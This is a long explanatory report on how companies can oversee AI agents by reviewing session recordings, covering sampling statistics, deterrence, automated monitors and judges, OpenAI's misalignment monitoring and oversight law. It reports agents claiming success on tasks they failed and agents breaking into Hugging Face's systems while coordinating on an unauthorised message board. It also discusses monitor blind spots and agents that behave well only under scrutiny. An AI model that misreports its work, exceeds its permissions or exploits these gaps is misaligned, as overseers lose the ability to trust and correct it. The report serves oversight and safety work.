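Review misses any one incident with probability 1 − e, where e is effective coverage. If k incidents are independent, meaning that catching or missing one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^k

At the illustrative company, review has a 1.25 percent chance of catching a single incident. For 20 incidents, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9875^20, or about 22 percent. That chance reaches 95 percent at 239 incidents.

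| Effective coverage | Chance of catching at least one of 20 incidents | Incidents needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% | 1,197 |
| 0.75% | 14% | 398 |
| 1.25% | 22% | 239 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 119 |

The illustrative company's reviewers catch, on average, one incident in 80, so the first one they catch is on average the 80th to occur. How much this matters depends on how common the incidents are. If one action in a thousand is a small mistake, the agents make about 328 mistakes a day and reviewers catch about four, so they soon learn what the typical ones look like. If an agent leaks a customer's file once a month, reviewers will take nearly seven years on average to catch a leak.

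Incidents often aren't independent. If all 20 occur in the same half-hour session, anyone who watches it will almost certainly notice at least one, so the company's chance of finding out is about the same as the chance that someone watches that session, 2.5 percent. If the incidents were spread over 20 sessions, the company's chance would be 22 percent.

A fault can also recur across many sessions, for example when all 100 agents follow the same mistaken instruction. Reviewers then have many chances to see it, but they may miss it every time. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of all kinds of fault and never recognise the other half. The average detection rate is still 0.5, but the chance of catching a recurring fault can't rise above 50 percent, however often it recurs. After 239 occurrences it would be just under 50 percent, not 95. A second reviewer with different expertise would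 help, because the first lacks the knowledge to recognise some kinds of fault.

When a reviewer recognises a recurring fault, staff can search the logs for the same action in other sessions and fix the instruction for every agent at once. Recognising one fault may then lead to hundreds being fixed, so effective coverage understates how useful review is for recurring faults.

Long-lasting faults are easier to notice than brief ones. If an agent works in the wrong customer's account for half an hour, a reviewer watching the session has many chances to see the name at the top of the screen. A team might catch nearly all such faults in the sessions it watches, but if it watches only 2.5 percent of sessions from beginning to end, it would still catch at most 2.5 percent of them overall.

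### Estimating how often faults occur

A random sample of sessions can also show how common faults are. Reviewers may miss some faults, so the company can estimate the share of sessions with a fault by dividing the share reviewers report by the probability that they notice a fault when there is one. If reviewers report faults in 15 of 300 sessions, or 5 percent, and they catch the fault in half of the sessions that have one, the estimate is 10 percent.

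With 300 sessions, the 5 percent report rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone. If reviewers detect half of all faults (d = 0.5), the true fault rate is between about 5 and 15 percent. Uncertainty about d matters about as much, since the same 15 reports imply a fault rate of 17 percent if d is 0.3 and 6 percent if it is 0.8. Watching more sessions would reduce only the uncertainty from chance, so some of the reviewers' time is better spent measuring d with planted faults.

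Reviewers also report faults that aren't there. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on testing for a parasitic disease, adds the expected false positives to the true ones before estimating how common the disease is. If 2 percent of sessions contain a fault, and reviewers notice half of those faults and wrongly reject 1 percent of good sessions, about half of their reports will be false. The simplest remedy is to have somebody confirm each report. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, assumes that follow-up removes every false positive.

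#### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers watch n random sessions and see no fault, the true rate may still be above zero. The chance that they report nothing is (1 − p × d)^n. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, we set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p × d comes to about 3 ÷ n when n is large, and

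p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d)

with 95 percent confidence. With perfect detection this is the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from finding none. Dividing by d builds that question into the formula.

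Suppose the illustrative company's 800 recorded hours consist of 1,600 half-hour sessions. If reviewers watch 300 sessions without seeing a fault, the upper limit on the share of sessions with faults is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.5), or 2 percent. As many as 32 sessions a day could therefore contain faults. The team watches 40 sessions a day, so it needs seven and a half working days to establish even this limit.

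| Sessions watched with no fault seen | Working days needed | Upper limit at d = 0.3 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| 300 | 7.5 | 3.3% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 75 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

To show that a fault affects fewer than one session in 10,000, the team would have to review 60,000 sessions without finding it, which would take six years. The company would probably have replaced the agents' model several times by then, and recordings of the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. Meanwhile, a fault that affected one session in 10,000 would occur about once every six days.

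Reviewing a sample of recordings cannot prove that faults never happen. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that proving with certainty that animals are free of a disease would require a perfect test of every animal. Proving that agents are free of faults would likewise require reviewers to watch every recording and make no mistakes.

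#### Common faults and rare severe ones

TIGTA's 2026 audit shows what a small sample can measure. Its auditors listened to 200 of nearly 3.8 million calls the IRS had recorded over three months. In 52 calls, or 26 percent, the taxpayer didn't receive good service, usually because the call was cut off or the wait on hold was too long. From this sample, they estimated that about a million taxpayers had poor service.

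The auditors had listened to about 0.005 percent of the calls. This was enough because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not its share of the total. The estimates were still rough. For one of the two groups of phone lines, the auditors estimated that 251,502 taxpayers had poor service, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 107,420 to 521,679.

A severe fault that affected one call in 10,000 would have occurred about 380 times in those three months, but the auditors' sample would have had only a 2 percent chance of including at least one of those calls. Their 26 percent figure would have been just as accurate whether or not it did. Likewise, a company can reliably estimate how often its agents mistype addresses without knowing whether one of them occasionally emails medical records to strangers. If a single severe fault costs as much as thousands of minor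 ones, the overall fault rate is a poor guide to the company's losses.

### Choosing which footage to watch

Reviewers can spend their 20 hours on 40 whole sessions or on short clips from many more. If they watch one five-minute clip per session, they can sample 240 sessions a day, or 15 percent of the total. The table shows the chance that at least part of a fault appears in the footage they watch.

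| How long the fault is visible | Whole sessions | Five-minute clips |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| The whole half-hour session | 2.5% | 15% |

Clips are better for finding long-lasting faults and, on these figures, no worse for finding brief ones. But the reviewer has to read another instruction for each clip. If that takes a minute, the team reviews about 18 recorded hours a day instead of 20, and the figures for clips fall by a tenth.

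Clips also leave out context. If the agent read an invoice in minute 3 and entered the amount in minute 12, a five-minute clip can't contain both, so the reviewer can't tell whether the amount is right. Five clean minutes don't show that the rest of the session was clean, so the company can't count clips as sessions in the zero-fault formula. It would do better to use clips to look for agents in the wrong program or account, and to review whole sessions to check whether agents did what they were told.

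A five-person team can improve its review most by watching more of the sessions where a fault would do the most damage. Suppose a tenth of the sessions involve payments and contain 60 percent of the severe faults. A random sample of 40 sessions includes about four with payments. If reviewers instead choose 30 of the 160 payment sessions and 10 of the 1,440 others, they watch 19 percent of the payment sessions and 0.7 percent of the rest. The share of severe faults that appear in watched footage rises from 2.5 to 11.5 percent. If reviewers detect half of the faults in the footage they watch, the share they catch rises from 1.25 to 5.8 percent.

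The gain depends on knowing where the severe faults are. If payment sessions, which are a tenth of all sessions, contained only a tenth of the severe faults, the weighted sample would do no better than a random one, and if they contained less, it would do worse. In the simulations in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026), changing how a fixed number of audits was distributed changed the rate at which agents completed unsafe tasks by 42 percentage points. But the simulated auditor had accurate information about which agents were witnesses, and the researchers didn't test deployed agents.

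A weighted sample also gives misleading totals unless the company corrects for the weighting. Suppose 6 percent of payment sessions and 1 percent of the others contain a fault. The overall rate is 1.5 percent, but the rate among the 40 chosen sessions is about 4.8 percent. To correct this, the company has to calculate a rate for each type of session and weight it by that type's share of all sessions.

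The correction can change the result. In one group, TIGTA's auditors took 50 calls from each of two phone lines, although one line had more than 17 times as many recordings as the other. They found poor service in 16 percent of the calls from the busier line and 20 percent from the other, and applied the plain average of 18 percent to the whole group. Weighting the lines by number of recordings would have given 16 percent.

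The 10 ordinary sessions are still worth watching, because a company that reviews only what it considers risky can't discover that its idea of risk is wrong. The team should pick them at random from all ordinary sessions, including those the agent abandoned. But at 10 a day, the team would need 30 working days to watch 300. Software that reads every session could direct reviewers more precisely than a rule based on the type of task, but it also makes errors.

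### Deterrence through random review

Review may also deter misuse. Mathematicians study deterrence through inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may be tempted to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control work in the 1960s and lists auditing and environmental surveillance among its later uses.

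Consider an employee who could use an agent to copy customer records for a competitor. The employee gains g if nobody notices, loses f if somebody does, and gets nothing extra by behaving honestly. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, uses payoffs of this form. If the chance of being caught is e, the employee's expected gain is (1 − e) × g − e × f, so breaking the rule doesn't pay when

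e ≥ g ÷ (g + f)

At an effective coverage of 1.25 percent, the loss f has to be at least 79 times the gain g. For a gain of $500, the loss has to be at least $39,500, and dismissal could easily cost someone that much. For a gain of $50,000, it has to be almost $4 million, which no employer can credibly threaten. At the thousand-agent company, where effective coverage is 0.25 percent, the loss has to be at least 399 times the gain. Random review at these rates can deter petty misuse by people who value their jobs, but preventing valuable thefts requires other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can open.

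In this kind of calculation, an employer can make up for rare checks with heavy penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that in its model people's behaviour depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. According to the paper, combinations with the same product aren't equally good for everyone involved. A very heavy penalty is especially hard to defend when reviewers make mistakes, as IRS reviewers did in nearly 6 percent of the evaluations that auditors checked.

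#### Why the timing should be unpredictable

An employee who knows when reviewers will look can wait and break the rules at another time. In Melvin Dresher's inspection game, an inspector has fewer inspections than days, and the other player can see when each inspection takes place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose a manager has one inspection in a five-day week, and the penalty for a violation that is caught equals the gain from one that isn't. The manager should inspect on Monday with probability 1/6. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/5 on Tuesday, 1/4 on Wednesday and 1/3 on Thursday, and the manager should always inspect on Friday.

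The employee can still gain by waiting for the inspection and breaking the rule the next day. This works unless the inspection falls on Friday, which happens a third of the time, so the employee's expected gain is two-thirds of g. Von Stengel shows that if the manager can commit to this random schedule in advance, the employee obeys the rule as long as an inspection remains. Once the manager has used the last one, nothing deters the employee for the rest of the week.

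Session recordings largely avoid this problem. A reviewer can open Tuesday's recording on Thursday without the employee knowing, so the employee never learns that the week's checks are over. The result also depends on the inspector always detecting the violation when looking on the right day. If the inspector detected it only half the time, each inspection would deter less.

Complete secrecy about audits can weaken deterrence. In Lukyanov's model, the inspected party doesn't know whether the inspector can carry out many audits. Each period without an audit makes the inspector seem more likely to be weak, and a long enough run of such periods can lead to violations even when the inspector is trying as hard as possible. An audit that finds nothing can reverse this, because it shows that the inspector can still check. The illustrative company could tell its staff each month how many sessions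 its reviewers watched and what they found, without revealing which sessions they would choose next.

#### Whether review can deter an AI agent

All of this assumes that whoever is inspected knows about the checks, cares about the penalty and can choose to behave differently. That is reasonable for an employee planning a theft, but not for an employee who writes a careless instruction or an agent that misreads an account number, because neither has decided to do anything wrong. Most of the faults reviewers look for are probably unintentional in this way, and the prospect of review won't make them rarer.

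An AI agent also has no salary to lose. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence to AI by putting the penalty into the training. One model answers questions, another decides whether to check the answers, and both receive rewards or penalties that change how they behave later. The paper calls a behaviour "incentivised" if training makes it more likely, whether or not the model thinks about being caught.

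In their model's equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the temptation to misbehave divided by the gap between the reward for a good result and the penalty for a bad one. If the temptation is worth 1 point and the gap is 10 points, the checking rate is 10 percent. With the same temptation, the gap would have to be 80 points at the illustrative company's effective coverage. The researchers tested a related method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method adjusted the rewards during training and reduced false answers to programming problems by as much as 52 percent.

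A company that rents its agents' model usually can't train it on what reviewers find. The reviewers can correct an agent's instructions or reduce its permissions, but the model stays the same unless its developer trains it on their findings. Storing more recordings of such an agent therefore doesn't deter it.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that strong penalties can weaken the reason to keep checking. When the answering model nearly always behaves well, reviewers spend time on checks and find almost nothing. After several months with no problems found, a manager could decide that the checks aren't worth the time and cut the review team, without knowing whether the agents would behave as well if nobody checked them.

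*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing AI agents at random as well as in response to warnings, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. If an agent could tell which sessions reviewers would watch, those recordings would reveal little about how it behaved in the others.

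## Using software to choose what people watch

The illustrative company's reviewers can watch 40 of each day's 1,600 half-hour sessions. Instead of choosing them at random or by type of task, the company could have software, called a monitor, examine every session and flag only the suspicious ones for people to watch. The monitor can be an AI model that reads the agent's log and screenshots, or a statistical program that looks for unusual behaviour. It can also read the logs of direct tool calls, which don't appear in the video.

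### How many flags people have to review

A monitor flags some sessions correctly and others by mistake. The false alarm rate is the share of faultless sessions that it flags. The reviewers' load is

load = (faulty sessions × share caught + faultless sessions × false alarm rate) × review time per session

Suppose 8 of the 1,600 sessions contain a fault, and the monitor catches 75 percent of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It then flags 6 faulty sessions and about 32 faultless ones. At half an hour each, these 38 sessions make 19 hours of recordings, just within the team's capacity of 20.

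Reviewers who notice half of the faults in the flagged sessions they watch would find 3 of the 8. By watching random sessions, they would find 0.1 a day, or one every two working weeks. With the monitor, the same five people would find 30 times as many faults. Of the five faults they would still miss, two are in sessions the monitor didn't flag and three are in sessions a reviewer watched.

Almost all sessions are faultless, so the load depends mainly on the false alarm rate. At a rate of 10 percent, the monitor would produce about 159 false flags and the load would be 83 recorded hours, four times what the team can watch. Reviewers who watched a random quarter of the flagged sessions would find about 0.7 faults a day, seven times as many as they would find by watching random sessions, but most of the monitor's correct flags would go unwatched.

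Larger fleets need much better monitors. With 1,000 agents, ten reviewers and the same share of faulty sessions, reviewing the correct flags would take 30 of the team's 40 hours. The other 10 hours would be enough to review 20 false flags among almost 16,000 faultless sessions, so the false alarm rate could be no higher than 0.13 percent.

A company can reduce the load by having a slower, more thorough monitor check the flags before people see them. If that monitor dismissed 80 percent of the false flags and kept 90 percent of the correct ones, the 83 hours of review would fall to about 19, and reviewers would find 2.7 faults a day.

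### Measuring what the monitor misses

After reviewing the 38 flagged sessions, the team has time to watch one more hour of recordings a day, enough for two of the 1,562 unflagged sessions. Two of the unflagged sessions contain a fault that the monitor missed. If reviewers picked sessions at random and noticed half the faults in those they watched, they would find a missed fault about once every three years.

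The company would therefore have little idea how well its monitor works. If the share of faults the monitor catches fell from 75 to 25 percent, reviewers would find one fault a day instead of three. Managers would see the same drop if the agents had become more reliable, so they could easily conclude that the agents had improved when the monitor had got worse.

Reserving time for unflagged sessions helps only a little. If reviewers spent 5 of their 20 hours on them, they would find a missed fault about once every 156 working days, and the faults they found through flags would fall from 3 to 2.4 a day. Running recordings with planted faults through the monitor and counting how many it flags would be quicker and take little of the reviewers' time, but it tests only the kinds of fault somebody has thought of. Reviewers still need the random sample to find other kinds.

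### Alarms based on an agent's behaviour

Monitoring would take the fewest resources if the agent reported its own failures. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CURA* on 361 tasks from OSWorld, using an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus. The agent failed 71 tasks. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. In about 9,100 calls to the model, it never used its command for declaring failure.

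The agent often wrote about its difficulties as it worked. In one failed run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning but later reported the task as done. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception.

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, ignores the final claim and looks for signs of struggle while the agent works. After each step it takes six measurements:

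- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working"
- how unusual the step's timing, length of reasoning and change on the screen are, compared with successful runs
- how far the new screenshot differs from the one a simple model predicted
- how much text the agent produced
- two measures of whether the agent is visiting new screens or returning to old ones

CURA combines these into a score for the step, scaled so that an ordinary step scores around zero. It then updates a running total:

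new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + step score − 0.5)

Suspicious steps raise the total, and ordinary ones lower it towards zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which was about 17 at one of the settings tested. A single odd step usually wouldn't trigger the alarm, but nine steps in a row with a score of 2.5 would, because they would raise the total from 0 to 18.

To set the threshold, the company first chooses a maximum false alarm rate, such as 10 percent. The method then uses a set of successful runs to find a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit, with 95 percent confidence. It doesn't need any examples of failure, which helps when a company's agents rarely fail. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch, and it applies only to runs similar to those in the set.

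The table shows the results at three budgets. The last two columns apply them to the example company, with 8 faulty sessions a day and reviewers who watch a random selection of flags if they can't watch them all.

| False-alarm budget | Actual false alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended | Flagged hours a day | Faults reviewers find a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 20 | 1.1 |
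| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 54 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 129 | 0.4 |

The monitor's most sensitive setting flags the most failures but gives the company the worst result, because reviewers review less than a sixth of the flags. A company with a fixed number of reviewers should choose the setting that roughly fills their time, even if the monitor then misses most failures.

CURA's advantage over simpler methods also disappears at the strict setting. On runs kept out of its calibration, it caught 24 percent of failures at the 5 percent budget, while an alarm that only tracked how much text the agent produced caught 27 percent. CURA did better than the alarm at the two looser budgets, catching 41 percent of failures against 34 percent at one and 56 against 38 percent at the other, but the illustrative company doesn't have the review capacity for either budget.

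At nine seconds a step, a warning of 31 steps gives a person between four and five minutes. That is enough for someone waiting for alarms but not for a reviewer in the middle of another session. Software can respond immediately. Kumar and colleagues also tested this by rerunning 70 of the failed tasks and having a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in whenever the alarm went off. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. When Opus 5 instead planned all 70 tasks from the start, 23 also succeeded. The researchers think chance variation between reruns could account for 13 of the successes in each group.

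#### Faults that leave no sign of struggle

CURA's success depended heavily on the type of task. At the 10 percent budget, it caught 61 percent of failures in tasks that used several programs, 22 percent in browser tasks, and none in tasks that used the media player or word processor. In most of the failures it missed, the agent finished quickly and smoothly and confidently reported a wrong result. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style.

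This gap is serious for a company whose agents make payments, because an agent that misreads an account number and types it without hesitation behaves just like one that read it correctly.

A monitor can also stop working properly when the company changes its agents. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model, CURA's false alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. If the same happened to the illustrative company's 2 percent monitor, the review load would rise from 19 to 51 hours a day until somebody recalibrated the monitor.

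These results come from one agent and 71 failures, and the agent wasn't trying to avoid detection. Kumar and colleagues advise against training an agent on its monitor's verdicts, because the agent could learn to hide its failures from the monitor. Developers who build penalties into training therefore need to keep at least one monitor out of it.

### AI models as judges of finished runs

Comparing a run with its instruction makes a smooth failure easier to catch. An AI model can act as a judge, reading the instruction, actions and screenshots to decide whether the agent succeeded.

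*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of requirements from the instruction alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the list. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones closely. Then it scores the run, looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and decides whether the user would consider the task done.

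The researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with people's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The verifier scored 0.64 on 140 runs that in-house experts labelled and 0.58 on 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. Pairs of outside annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with each other. The verifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a fairly modest standard.

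The Universal Verifier accepted only 1 percent of failed runs in the in-house set and 8 percent in the other, while an older judge, WebVoyager, accepted 45 and 60 percent, respectively. But the Universal Verifier also rejected 32 and 31 percent of the runs that people considered successful. A researcher choosing runs to train a new agent can tolerate losing a third of the good ones. At the illustrative company, however, a monitor that rejected so many would produce about 500 flags a day, and the company would need more than 60 reviewers to watch the flagged runs.

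Some of those rejections may have been right. When the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed about one in six of their judgments, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier had found failures the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since people miss many faults, but a confident written explanation can also persuade people of something false. Without an independent check of the changed judgments, it is hard to tell how much of the 31 percent is false alarms.

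Lù and colleagues tested judges on longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. Their best judge on the harder tasks was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used software tools to search through the screenshots. It rejected 90 percent of the bad runs but also 28 percent of the good ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model that received the whole run at once, rejected 62 percent of the bad runs and only 6 percent of the good ones.

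| Judge | Bad runs rejected | Good runs rejected | Flagged hours a day | Faults reviewers find a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels | 99% | 32% | 259 | 0.3 |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels | 92% | 31% | 250 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 90% | 28% | 228 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 75% | 23% | 188 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 62% | 6% | 52 | 0.9 |

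The last two columns again assume the illustrative company's 8 faulty sessions and 20 hours of review. The judge that misses the most bad runs would help reviewers most, because it wastes the least of their time.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for routine work. Lù and colleagues put a task in the harder set if three other models had often misjudged it. On the 683 easier tasks, Qwen's average accuracy across good and bad runs was 96 percent. If it made errors equally often on both, its false alarm rate would be 4 percent, which would still give the company 36 hours of flags a day. The judges in the test date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. To keep the flags within the team's 20 hours, they could wrongly reject no more than about 2 percent of good runs.

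Judges also depend on having the right instruction. When Lù and colleagues withheld it, Qwen 3.6 27B rated 98.9 percent of the full runs successful, whether or not the agent had done what the user asked. Even with the instruction, the judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, where the agent did what it was told but also did something harmful. A company that uses a judge as its monitor could get very few flags for the most damaging faults.

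### Reviewers who tire as flags increase

This section has so far assumed that reviewers ignore the flags they can't get to. In practice, they might try to clear them all and pay less attention to each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for a coding agent that asks a person to approve its riskier actions, such as deleting files.

In the model, software gives each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent:

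reliability = the larger of 0.2 and (1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60 percent reliable at the 45th review and 20 percent reliable from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. If the reviewer had to check all 125, they would be only 20 percent reliable for about half of them.

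| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too many actions lowers safety here because the harmless ones use up attention needed for dangerous ones later. Sending too few is also unsafe, since the software then approves dangerous actions by itself. The safest share of actions to send lies somewhere in between.

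Turan's experiment used a simulated reviewer and no people. He chose the numbers that describe how the reviewer tires, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer starts out making no mistakes, unlike real people who check agents' work. Turan also reports that AI models playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

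The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is better supported by evidence. If the false alarm rate of the illustrative company's monitor rises from 2 to 10 percent, the share of flags that contain a fault falls from one in six to one in 28. Reviewers could therefore miss more of the faults as false flags increase, even if they aren't tired.

Video reviewers would also run out of time. To clear 165 flags a day, each of the five would have to review 33 sessions in six hours, which leaves 11 minutes per session instead of 45. They would presumably miss more faults, but skimming every flagged session would still find more than carefully watching 40 of them, as long as reviewers noticed at least 12 percent of the faults in the sessions they skimmed. Whether extra flags do harm therefore depends on how sharply detection falls when reviewers speed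 up, and nobody appears to have measured this for people reviewing agents' recordings.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI uses this arrangement on its own coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed the agents' work at the highest reasoning effort. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and gave none the highest severity rating. About 1,000 moderate-severity alerts went to people, a figure that the technology news site IT Brief UK also gives. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

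Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million, people saw no more than about one run in 10,000, or seven a day. A small team could study each one thoroughly. At the same rate, the illustrative company would get one flag every six days.

However, the number of alerts doesn't show how many faults the monitor missed. OpenAI's agents may have behaved well, or the company may have set the monitor to raise very few alerts. The same uncertainty applies when a developer uses flags to compare models. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement if the monitor catches the same share of both models' faults.

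OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring that the company had in place by October 2026: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The layers run in sequence, and people respond after the last one. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It checks the monitors by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and by auditing current internal traffic. These audits can reveal faults the monitors missed if they include runs that no monitor flagged.

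Outside testers have found gaps in this kind of monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July.

A monitor also can't flag faults in sessions it doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which says that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that it wasn't running on those agents. The company made this judgment about its own monitor in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, but the report does show that no monitor's alarm reached anyone in time. If the illustrative company's monitor covered only 80 percent of sessions, reviewers would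 find 2.4 faults a day instead of 3.

### Reading the records after an incident

The break-in also produced an unusually large set of records for people to investigate. It involved about 1,200 agents, which had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

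According to Henry, their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. If all three had done nothing but read transcripts for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had 6.6 minutes per transcript. Reviewers in Badave and colleagues' audit needed 8 to 12 minutes per run, so three people could not have read every transcript carefully. An investigation on this scale needs software to search and sort the records, even though everyone involved already knows that something went wrong and roughly when.

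## When watching recordings stops being meaningful oversight

The illustrative company can truthfully tell its customers that people review its agents' recordings, because five people do so every working day. Without a monitor, these reviewers catch about one fault in 80. Whether that is meaningful oversight depends on what the reviewers know, what they can do about a fault, and what the company wants the review to achieve.

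### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who reviews recordings can lack any one of these.

A reviewer who watches a recording the next day has no control over a payment that has already left the bank. They can still influence the agent's later sessions if they can correct its instructions or withdraw its permissions, but they have very little influence if they can only file a report that nobody has to answer.

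To have access to the facts about a session, a reviewer needs the recording, the agent's instruction and the log of any direct tool calls. A reviewer with all three can be well informed about that session, but at the illustrative company, the team knows nothing about the 1,560 sessions a day that nobody opens.

Self-control means acting on one's own judgment despite tiredness, boredom or pressure. A reviewer may suspect that a session deserves a second look but move on because more sessions are waiting.

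Reviewers' intentions depend partly on how the employer sets up the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which draws on Sterz and colleagues here, recommends that employers choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved, and that they drop targets that reward volume. If a finance team saves money by using agents and also reviews their work, its members have a reason not to check it too closely.

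Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an alert, well-meaning expert with a perfect recording still can't stop a payment the agent made the day before.

### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor it, understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

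The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it sets no minimum share of activity that people must review. The only number it gives is for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The annotated *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that both dates apply to the oversight article.

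Many computer-use agents may never fall under Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends largely on what they are for. An agent that decides who gets a place on a training course could be high-risk, while one that enters invoices probably isn't. They also consider the oversight rules ill-suited to systems that companies want to run largely without people.

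#### Decisions about people

Data protection law can apply even when an agent isn't high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts strict conditions on decisions that significantly affect someone if a machine makes them alone or a person approves them without real scrutiny. European and UK regulators have advised that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

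The UK has since added the idea to its version of the GDPR, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The law on police data, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now contains the same phrase, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

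- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system and its limits
- consider the relevant data

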